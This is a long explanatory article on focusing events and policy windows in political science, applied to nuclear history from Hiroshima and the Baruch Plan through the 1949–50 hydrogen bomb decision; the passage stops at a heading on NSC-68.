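# Focusing events and policy windows in nuclear history

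## What are focusing events and policy windows?

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon event that causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. A policy window is a short period when a problem has attention and changing policy becomes politically possible. Political scientists use the two ideas together to explain why a government can do nothing about a problem for years and then legislate on it within months.

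Between the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 and the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, several shocks made nuclear danger a leading political issue. New laws, agencies and treaties followed some of them, and larger arsenals followed others. Some accidents that could have caused a nuclear explosion or a war changed very little. This history matters to people who work on AI safety because some of them expect a "warning shot", an incident short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger credible.

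### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard model in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon treated noticing a problem, drawing up options and choosing one as three separate streams of activity that can run in any order. He rejected the view that governments go through these steps in sequence and pick the best option.

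The problem stream contains far more problems than any government has time for. One may gain attention because a statistic worsens, because an existing programme draws complaints, or because something dramatic happens. Kingdon doubted that a dramatic event could do much alone. Such an event holds attention best when it confirms a worry that people already have, or when a second event soon follows. In his transport interviews, people mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the following year.

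Proposals develop in the policy stream, where researchers, congressional staff, planners and interest groups criticize and revise one another's ideas. To survive, a proposal has to look technically workable, fit the specialists' values, cost a tolerable amount, and have some chance of acceptance by the public and elected politicians. A serious proposal may take years to mature, while attention can shift to a new problem in a day, so the proposal usually has to exist before the attention arrives. Cairney and Zahariadis add that policy makers may give a problem sustained attention only when they know a solution is available.

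The politics stream includes elections, changes of personnel, pressure from organised groups and shifts in the national mood. An administration that has refused a measure for years may still refuse it after a disaster, while its successor may want the measure for its own reasons.

A window opens when the three streams meet, and most windows close before anyone uses them. A summary of Kingdon's book in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, gives the usual reasons: the problem seems to have gone away, people conclude that nothing will come of the effort, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges from the competing proposals. Advocates can work on the last of these before a window opens. Those who win a weak measure may help close the window, because the measure can make the problem look solved.

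Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneur" for a person who invests time, energy and reputation in linking a proposal to a problem when the opportunity arises. The entrepreneur may be a senator, a civil servant, a scientist or the head of a pressure group. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, reduces the work to framing the problem, having a solution ready, and exploiting whatever motive policy makers have to choose it. Cairney and Zahariadis quote Kingdon as saying that such "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

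Entrepreneurs seldom work alone, and a second body of theory describes the coalitions they join. An advocacy coalition is a set of officials, experts and groups who share beliefs about a policy and act together over years. Howlett and colleagues (2016) describe how such actors promote particular definitions of a problem and particular solutions to it. In nuclear policy, one coalition might include physicists, a few senators and some diplomats, while its rival might include air force officers, other senators and the directors of weapons laboratories. A coalition keeps promoting its proposal through long periods when the proposal gets little attention from others.

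A problem can also get attention without leading to a law. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews work that divides Kingdon's policy window into an agenda window and a decision window. In the agenda window, policy entrepreneurs attach a proposal to a problem. In the decision window that follows, they have to bargain over the proposal, win enough party votes and get it past vetoes. Many proposals reach the decision window but are never adopted. A treaty requires more steps than a statute because governments must negotiate it with rivals, sign it and then ratify it at home.

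The model's looseness has helped make it popular but has also drawn criticism. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the model, but only 334 that set out to apply it. Scholars often define its terms differently. Almost any reform will look like a meeting of three streams in hindsight, so the model is more useful as a list of things to look for than as proof of cause.

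### Birkland's definition of a focusing event

Kingdon used "focusing event" broadly, to mean a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policy maker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, limited the term to crises and disasters. His book *After Disaster* (1997) and his 1998 article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* use a five-part definition.

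A focusing event is sudden, which excludes slow trends as well as protests and other occasions that the main actors can plan to their own advantage. It is also rare, because specialists learn little from one more event of a kind they have often seen. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a definable place or community, which makes it visible. A plane crash, for example, gets more notice than the many scattered road accidents that together kill more people. Finally, the public and policy makers learn of the event at virtually the same time, so officials cannot prepare an account of it or keep it quiet before the public hears. An accident that a government hides does not meet this condition, however dangerous it was.

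The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska, one of Birkland's cases, meets all five criteria. It is much harder to say whether *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, meets them.

| Criterion | Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | *The Day After*, November 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The ship struck a reef without warning | The network, ABC, scheduled and advertised the broadcast |
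| Rare | It was the largest tanker spill in US waters up to that time | Few network dramas had shown American cities after a nuclear attack |
| Harmful, or a sign of greater harm | Oil killed birds and sea mammals and fouled the shore | The film did no harm itself, but depicted a possible one |
| Concentrated | Prince William Sound and the people who fished there | The story had a setting, but the danger was national |
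| Public and policy makers learn together | News of the wreck reached both at once | The public saw it on one evening, and some officials had seen it earlier |

The film is not a focusing event under Birkland's definition, because it was a planned broadcast and nothing happened except that people watched it. It could count as a symbol under Kingdon's wider definition. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. People adopted the symbol because they already sensed the problem, and it strengthened a shift in opinion that was already under way. Anyone who credits a film with changing nuclear policy therefore has to ask what was already changing before the broadcast.

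Birkland has since softened the contrast. He had once assumed that a disaster would make its own causes clear, but in a conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he argues that large disasters also become symbols, and that participants attach whatever meaning suits their aims. After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the measures within its power.

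Birkland calls events "potential" focusing events because it takes time to tell how much attention they have focused. In his own research, he looked for effects over the two years after an event. Signé, summarising the 1998 article, lists conditions that make an effect more likely: existing public interest in the subject, clear causes and harms, and organised groups ready to mobilise. A disaster that meets none of these conditions may dominate the news for a week without changing policy.

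### Who gains from a shock

Advocates on any side of an issue can use an open policy window to advance their proposals. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States quickly passed the Patriot Act, which widened the powers of police and intelligence agencies. Birkland notes that many of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. Similarly, after a nuclear shock such as news that a rival has a new weapon, advocates can argue for an agreement to limit such weapons or for building more of them. Both arguments are plausible at the time, but a side that has already drafted a budget request has an advantage over one that has only a general goal.

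The simplest way to defend existing policy after a focusing event is to delay. Birkland describes reformers hurrying to promote their measure while people are alarmed, and opponents trying to slow things down until people start to consider its cost. Opponents can also play the event down. After the Exxon Valdez spill, oil industry representatives testified to congressional committees less often than they had before it. When they did testify, they preferred to talk about oil spills in general, while environmental groups named particular spills. Some of this is tactical, but defenders who call an event a fluke may also be right, in which case a law written in response to it can be a bad one.

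### What preparation might change

A ready proposal is a written measure that existed before the event and was specific enough to adopt or negotiate from. Prepared advocates are people who already had a position, an organisation and access to decision makers. The claim that both "matter" combines three different effects.

Preparation might also affect whether a government adopts anything at all, which is the strongest claim and the hardest to test. Bills on oil spills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years when the Exxon Valdez hit a reef in 1989, and Congress passed a law in 1990. The long deadlock shows that ready proposals were not enough until the spill broke it, but there is no way to know whether Congress would have passed a law after the spill without the earlier bills.

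A shock may also affect what the government adopts. If it is so large that leaders feel they must act, the drafts already in circulation determine what they do. The hijackers of 2001 carried small weapons past airport checkpoints and forced their way into cockpits. The debate that followed covered screening and cockpit doors, as one would expect, but also bomb detection equipment and checks on airport employees. Most of these ideas had been around for some time, and the attacks gave their supporters a chance to combine them in one package.

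Preparation might also affect how fast a government acts. The Patriot Act became law within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks, while the commission that investigated them reported in 2004, long after the main decisions. A government can act that fast because the text already exists. The drawback is that the text reflects what its supporters believed before the event and draws little on any inquiry into what went wrong.

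Advocates can have one of these effects without the others. They might determine a treaty's wording without influencing whether it comes about, or lead governments to reach an agreement a year earlier than they otherwise would have. A law's resemblance to an earlier proposal is weak evidence of influence, because so many proposals circulate at any time that a patient historian can find a similar one for nearly every law. The evidence is stronger if the earlier text was specific, identifiable people took it to the decision-makers, and the final measure kept features that a different draft would have lacked.

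### Four questions for each case

1. What had people written down before the event? A speech in favour of peace does not count for much here. A draft bill, a negotiating text or a technical report with recommendations does.
2. Who carried it? Someone had to bring the proposal to a president, a committee or a conference, and that person's access may explain as much as the proposal's merits.
3. What did governments adopt, and when? For a treaty, signature and entry into force can lie years apart, and a measure on paper may differ from a change in practice.
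4. What else could explain the outcome? A new leader, a shortage of money, a change in relations between the powers or a trend already under way may account for it. Birkland's own view is that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves.

### Some nuclear terms

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, either uranium or plutonium. The one that destroyed Hiroshima released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light hydrogen nuclei. It can be far more powerful, and the largest have released as much energy as many millions of tons of TNT.

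A power reactor also splits atoms, but at a controlled rate, to make heat for generating electricity. Ordinary reactor fuel contains too little of the readily split form of uranium to explode as a bomb does. In an accident, radioactive material can escape if the fuel overheats or if steam or gas bursts the structure. The civilian and military technologies still overlap, because plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for weapons, and reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in weapons.

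Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or placement of weapons, and states that accept the limits may keep their arsenals. Disarmament means getting rid of one class of weapons or all of them. A test ban, an agreement to stop nuclear test explosions, is arms control because states can keep all their existing warheads. It can be comprehensive, covering all tests, or limited, covering all except those underground.

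## Why did Hiroshima lead to civilian control at home but not to international control?

Few people outside a secret American programme knew that anyone was close to building an atomic bomb until the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. The news raised the questions of who in the United States should run the laboratories and factories that the Army had built during the war, and whether any country should be free to own such facilities. Congress settled the domestic question within a year by handing the plants to a civilian commission. The United Nations took up the international question, but its talks had effectively failed by the end of 1946.

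### What was on paper before Hiroshima

Scientists in the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, were writing about the post-war world by late 1944. That November a committee under the metallurgist Zay Jeffries gave the project's Chicago laboratory a paper known as the Jeffries Report. Most of it concerned research and peaceful uses. The committee also called for an international administration with police powers, but did not design one.

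Seven scientists from the same laboratory went further in June 1945. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to United Nations delegates, in a desert or on a barren island, before any use against Japan. They thought a surprise attack would ruin a later American offer to ban the weapon, because few countries would trust a government that had built it in secret and used it without warning. They expected that, without an agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other countries would need three or four years to catch up.

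The Franck Report's proposal to demonstrate the bomb was specific enough for a president to adopt, but its ideas for international control were much sketchier. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make bomb material on a large scale, but that would also rule out nuclear power. Or it could allow unlimited production and account for every pound of uranium, which would take more trust. The report also mentioned "denaturing", which meant diluting bomb material with other isotopes (variants of the same element) so that it would still run a reactor but would not explode. It described these ideas as "only some preliminary suggestions" for statesmen and lawyers to study. James Franck, who chaired the group that wrote the report, took it to Washington on 12 June. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise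 on atomic policy, repeated its advice to use the bomb.

Senior officials had made little progress on plans for international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the proposals of 1944 to 1946, and the early ones had little detail. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks, but he didn't explain how control would operate. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the government's wartime science, suggested only free exchange of scientific information and international inspection. Secretary of War Henry Stimson explained the problem clearly to President Truman in April 1945, but little serious work followed. Secrecy kept the number of people who could work on it very small, and the same officials were finishing a war and founding the United Nations.

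Before Hiroshima, a text was ready for domestic control of atomic energy but not for international control. Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, lawyers working for the War Department, had a draft bill in July 1945, when most of Congress had never heard of the bomb. According to its notes, the Interim Committee went through the draft's general principles, chose a name for the new body, and decided to pay the body's members by the day instead of giving them a salary.

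### The bill that was ready first

On 3 October 1945, Truman asked Congress to act quickly on atomic energy, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill the same day. It would have given a part-time commission of nine broad powers over atomic research and production. Serving officers could have sat on the commission, and an officer could have served as full-time administrator. Scientists who broke the security rules would have faced long prison terms. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the drafters wanted maximum security and military control long after the war.

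May held one day of hearings in the House and then tried to close them. Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, told Congress that the commission needed its sweeping powers. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, did not. They feared that part-time commissioners would leave military officers in charge, and that the penalties would stop physicists from discussing physics with one another.

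These scientists did not fit Kingdon's picture of advocates who wait with a solution at hand, because in October they had only an objection and some new local associations. In early November they joined the associations into a Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. About thirty of them went to Washington between October and December, where they briefed politicians, wrote articles and spoke on the radio. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, judges that they built influence "in excess of their numbers". They had just helped to end the war, and congressmen wanted to meet them.

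They were also lucky that some senators wanted jurisdiction over atomic energy. *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), published in New Zealand's Evening Post little more than a month after Hiroshima, reported that Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat, had introduced a bill for federal control, and that the Republican Arthur Vandenberg had called for a joint congressional committee. Congress did not create one then, but the Senate set up its own special committee under McMahon, which gave opponents of the May-Johnson bill another place to take their case. On 20 December McMahon introduced a new bill, which two government lawyers had drafted with advice from the scientists. It would put a full-time commission of five civilians in charge of the whole enterprise. Truman (1946) gave McMahon his views on the bill in a letter of 1 February, which the White House published the next day. By then the President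 had dropped the War Department's version and wanted an all-civilian commission.

Later that month news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic information. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have been the source of some of the press stories. Support for military control revived, and in March Vandenberg proposed an amendment that would have let a military board review anything it thought relevant to national defence, and appeal to the President. McMahon's committee accepted it over his objection. The scientists and their allies organised widespread protest, and in April Vandenberg agreed to narrower wording. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

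According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a full-time civilian commission in charge and gave it the final decision. A Military Liaison Committee could advise the commission on military applications, and a joint committee of Congress would oversee both. If the United States later joined an international control system, that agreement would override the Act wherever the two conflicted.

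The War Department's bill was ready first, but it lost to one written after Hiroshima. The department had a lead of more than two months over its rivals, and its allies in the House used that lead to try to avoid a debate. Their haste became an issue in itself, and the bill gave the scientists a precise text to attack. Being ready early helped the bill get onto the agenda, but its drafters had worked in secret and had never had to find out what the people it would govern thought of it.

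The losing side still got much of what it wanted. The final Act replaced the section on "dissemination" of information in McMahon's draft with one on its "control". Anyone who passed on secret atomic data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The commission could not share information on industrial uses with any foreign country, including Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The declaration of policy in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) put every peaceful aim below "the common defense and security". The civilian commission kept making bombs. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the country had about seven at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948.

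### The search for an international plan

The domestic fight also used up the scientists' time. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, they spent far more energy in 1946 on civilian control than on examining American plans for international control.

Those plans came slowly. In September 1945 Stimson, who was about to retire, urged the Cabinet to approach the Soviet Union directly, and some of his colleagues came away thinking he wanted to give Stalin the bomb. In November the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, came to Washington to discuss atomic energy. Bush wrote a plan for Secretary of State James Byrnes that month, and complained to Stimson that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized". On 15 November the three governments declared they would share basic science with all countries but hold back industrial know-how until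 there were safeguards against its military use. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission.

Bush had proposed moving in stages. Countries would first exchange scientific information, then accept inspection and reveal their raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Byrnes took a version of this to Moscow in December. The Soviet government agreed to a commission on condition that it answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, had a veto. On 24 January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote, and asked it to propose ways to eliminate atomic weapons and protect states that complied from those that cheated.

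A negotiating body now existed, but the United States had not yet decided what to propose to it. Byrnes gave that job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, who asked for a board of consultants. The board's leader, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a vast public power company. Oppenheimer was the only consultant with a deep knowledge of the physics, so he taught the others and did much of the drafting. They finished in about two months. The State Department published their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in late March, after it leaked.

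The consultants began from a doubt about inspection. If countries promised not to make bombs but kept their own mines and plants, inspectors would have to judge whether each plant was really for power or for weapons. Inspectors who did no research themselves would also fall behind the people they were watching. The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments altogether:

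1. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and run all uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, and every plant that could make bomb material.
2. It would carry out research, including research on weapons, so that its staff would know as much as any would-be cheat.
3. It would supply denatured fuel to countries for their own power stations and laboratories, which it would license and inspect.
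4. It would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed and governments seized what stood on their soil, no one country would come out far ahead.

Under this scheme inspectors would have had much less to prove, because any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The plan was ingenious and far more radical than anything governments accepted for other weapons at the time. But it had a bad technical flaw, because it relied heavily on denaturing, which Franck's group had mentioned nine months earlier, to separate safe work from dangerous work. Other scientists and Groves soon objected, correctly, that denaturing was impractical. The consultants were also silent or vague on the most delicate political matters. They did not discuss penalties or the veto, set no date for the United States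 to stop making bombs, and did not explain what would happen to its existing bombs.

### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. Accounts differ on how much he changed it. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, describes one major change, on enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe identify several, which they think made the plan more hawkish and friendlier to private business.

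Bernard Baruch opened the first meeting of the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 by saying that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that had almost nothing in common with Baruch's.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority owns them | Mostly private, under licence and inspection | Governments keep them |
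| Plants that could make bomb material | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them and promise not to make weapons |
| Penalties | Not discussed | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | No veto over punishment for atomic violations | The veto applies |
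| American bombs | Given up at the end of the process | Given up at the end of the process | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

The veto took up much of the argument that summer but probably mattered least. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke such a treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules. The order of the stages was a more serious obstacle. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as an early step, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium reserves, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to play. *Pravda* made a similar complaint about the stages. The United States tested two bombs at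 Bikini Atoll that July, when the talks were barely a month old.

Gromyko's proposal was no more acceptable to the Americans, who would have had to destroy their bombs at once and rely on a promise from a country that did not admit foreign inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviet government made the offer for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme.

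The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, uses documents from Stalin's files to follow his cables that autumn with Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned Molotov that the delegation appeared to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a new clause calling for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway reads this as an effort to look reasonable while denying the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council. The talks dragged on until November 1949, and by then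 the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Would an earlier plan have worked?

The argument that an earlier plan would have changed the outcome rests on timing. Hiroshima opened a policy window in August 1945, but the United States had no detailed plan for international control until March 1946 and presented none until June. Meanwhile, the mood turned against cooperation with the Soviet Union. February brought the spy scandal and the "Long Telegram" from Moscow, in which the American diplomat George Kennan argued against trying to cooperate with Stalin. In early March, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past their withdrawal date, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. A plan that reached Truman in September 1945 would have preceded these events and Baruch's appointment. The scientists were unhappy with that appointment but had no effective response to it.

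Public support for such a plan would have been shaky. In polls that Zaidi and Dafoe collect, about 70 per cent of Americans in September 1945 did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. In October, 67 per cent liked the idea of the major powers agreeing never to use atomic bombs in war, while 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council. Far more people approved of a promise not to use the bomb than of an institution with power over their own country.

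The bigger obstacle to international control was Stalin. He ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima. He did not want foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A memoir is weak evidence by itself, and Soviet sources for these years are still patchy, but Gromyko's view fits what Stalin did. If this is right, the Soviet side of the policy window closed before anyone in Washington could have finished drafting a proposal.

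American policy also worked against international control. From late 1945, Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, and many officials believed him, partly because he knew secrets that they did not. Franck's group had been far closer to the truth, but a government that expected a long monopoly had little reason to trade it away. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, which made the bomb look more valuable as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that better policymaking would have saved the talks, since any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to the regime. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, similarly argues in Asterisk that the American proposal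 had little chance because neither country's leader saw the bomb mainly as a common threat.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) attributes the survival of nuclear weapons partly to a failure of "macrosecuritisation", a term from international relations for persuading people that something threatens humanity as a whole and justifies extraordinary measures. Many scientists and some politicians accepted in 1945 that the bomb was such a threat, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time the danger was plain to most people, governments had built their defences around the bomb. They also believed that it made major wars rarer, which gave each new set of leaders a reason to keep it. In Kingdon's terms, this account places the failure in the problem stream, because Washington and Moscow did not agree on what the problem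 was and a better-drafted solution would not have changed that.

The two contests ended differently largely because of who had to agree. Nearly everyone in Congress thought the United States needed an atomic energy law, and they were arguing about who should be in charge. Congress could settle that by majority vote, and a bill introduced late could still win. International control needed the consent of both Stalin, who wanted the bomb, and the US government, which already had it.

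An earlier plan might still have improved the American offer. With six more months, critics could have exposed the weakness of denaturing before the plan became policy, and Truman might have presented a version without Baruch's additions. Nobody tried Bohr's approach, which was to make Stalin an offer before the bomb existed. The offer might have surprised Stalin, but news of the Manhattan Project would hardly have done so, because his spies were already reporting on it.

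## Why did the Soviet bomb and Sputnik speed up the arms race?

The Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Burr (2009), who collected the declassified American records, writes that Stalin's government didn't want to give the United States a new reason to speed up its own weapons work. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive dust in its filters. This triggered a new detection network's 112th alert, the first without a natural cause. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

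Officials knew about the Soviet test almost three weeks before the public did, so it only roughly meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It still surprised most of them. CIA analysts had estimated mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and they repeated that estimate in a paper of 20 September, three weeks after the explosion. Franck's group had made a much more accurate prediction in 1945.

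The first Soviet atomic bomb test in 1949 and the launch of the Sputnik satellite eight years later most helped people who wanted more weapons or more research. Their projects had been short of money or attention, and they could now point to something the Soviet Union had done sooner than expected.

### The campaign for the hydrogen bomb

Physicists had talked about a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super", since 1942. Edward Teller, the physicist who cared most about it, worked on little else in the last year of the war. Interest then faded. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that three senior physicists spent a combined total of about eleven months on the Super from 1947 to 1949. On 23 August 1949, six days before the Soviet test, Teller put it last on his list of subjects for a meeting at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

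The Super was only partly ready as a proposal. It had a place in the government's plans, but nobody had a design that worked. According to McMahon's letter to Truman of 21 November 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission expected its programme to produce a Super by about 1958. The weapon's supporters therefore had to ask for an existing project to go faster, rather than persuade anyone to start one.

On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, proposed an effort to build the Super comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. He made sure that his memorandum reached Truman and Senator Brien McMahon, who now chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. At Berkeley the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez had the same idea independently. They consulted Teller at Los Alamos on 7 October and had lunch with McMahon in Washington three days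 later. They told him that Russia was giving the Super top priority and might be ahead.

They had no direct evidence for this. They reasoned that a country unable to match the American stockpile of ordinary atomic bombs would try to leap past it, and they mentioned that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on light elements. But Kapitza was in disgrace and had lost his institute in 1946. Their guess was still partly right, because other Soviet physicists had been working on a thermonuclear design since 1948.

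McMahon, who had led the fight for civilian control three years earlier, became the Super's most forceful supporter in Congress. He wrote to Truman that he saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that killed as many people. By his figures, it would take 143 fission bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called a Soviet monopoly of the weapon "intolerable" and thought that the United States would not stop others by abstaining. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) added that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds.

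### What the General Advisory Committee recommended

The commission took its scientific advice from a General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of them met in Washington at the end of October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted more bomb material, atomic weapons for use on the battlefield, and continued work on "boosted" fission bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to increase their power, but no member would endorse a high-priority effort on the Super.

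Some of the reasons were technical. The bomb would probably need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that reactors would have to make in place of plutonium, and only a full test could show whether a design worked. The members still gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Their main objection was that the weapon would have few uses except killing the people of large cities. Once a fission bomb could ignite the fuel, adding more cheap deuterium (heavy hydrogen) would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted.

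The committee split over what the United States should promise. In a majority annex, Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. They thought the United States could respond adequately to a Soviet attack with Supers by using atomic bombs, and that restraint would set an example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex in even stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to a pledge by other nations. They argued that such a pledge would need no inspectors, because nobody could develop the weapon without a test, and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance.

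Lee DuBridge, one of the majority, later set out the military calculations. A weapon with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area, because the area grows as the two-thirds power of the energy. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could otherwise yield about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that a Super would destroy a given area for a half or a third of the price of using atomic bombs. That was a modest gain, and about thirty atomic bombs would be enough for any realistic target.

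The commissioners split three to two against the project. *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) reported their views to Truman on 9 November. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth were opposed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls, then develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

### Why the advisers lost

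The majority never convincingly explained what would happen if the Soviet Union built the Super anyway. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who liked Oppenheimer and had worked with him on the 1946 control plan, heard his case and then asked an associate how anyone could "persuade a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Fermi and Rabi had a better answer, the offer of a pledge, but it was in an annex that only the two of them signed, and no one with power took it up.

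The advisers' record also weakened their case. They had approved slow work on the Super since early 1947. As late as 21 October, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the commission, couldn't see why speeding up an existing programme should cause such a fuss. Galison and Bernstein fault the advisers for not explaining why they had changed their minds just when the Soviet test had alarmed everyone else.

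In 1945 and 1946 the scientists had beaten the War Department by taking their case to the public. This time they could not, because the debate was secret. When the story reached the *Washington Post* on 18 November, Truman barred officials and advising scientists from talking about it, and the advisers obeyed. They had also gone home after their October meeting, a decision Rabi later regretted, while Strauss, Teller and Lawrence kept lobbying.

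Opponents of the hydrogen bomb might have lost even if the debate had been open. A poll taken around the time of the decision found 73 per cent of Americans in favour of the bomb and 18 per cent against. But about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had suggested. If secrecy deprived the opponents of anything, it was probably the chance to win this compromise.

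By January two of the three commissioners who had voted against the Super were wavering. Acheson, under attack for "losing" China to the Communists, had joined Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson in supporting at least a test. Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal, who made up Truman's special committee, met the President on 31 January 1950. He had already decided, and the meeting lasted seven minutes. According to Oxford University Press's account, Truman asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?" Publicly, he said only that the commission would "continue" its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March, according to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

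The advisers had been right about the physics. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) acknowledged in August that nobody yet knew whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design early in 1951, and the United States tested a device of about ten megatons in November 1952.

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right to think the United States could wait, because its stockpile of fission bombs gave it time to catch up if the Soviet Union developed a hydrogen bomb first. It is less likely that American restraint would have stopped the Soviet project. According to the summary of a *Research note* in *International Security*, Soviet writers did not cite Truman's decision as a spur to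 their own work, which seems to have been driven largely by internal pressures.

### NSC-68 and the Korean War

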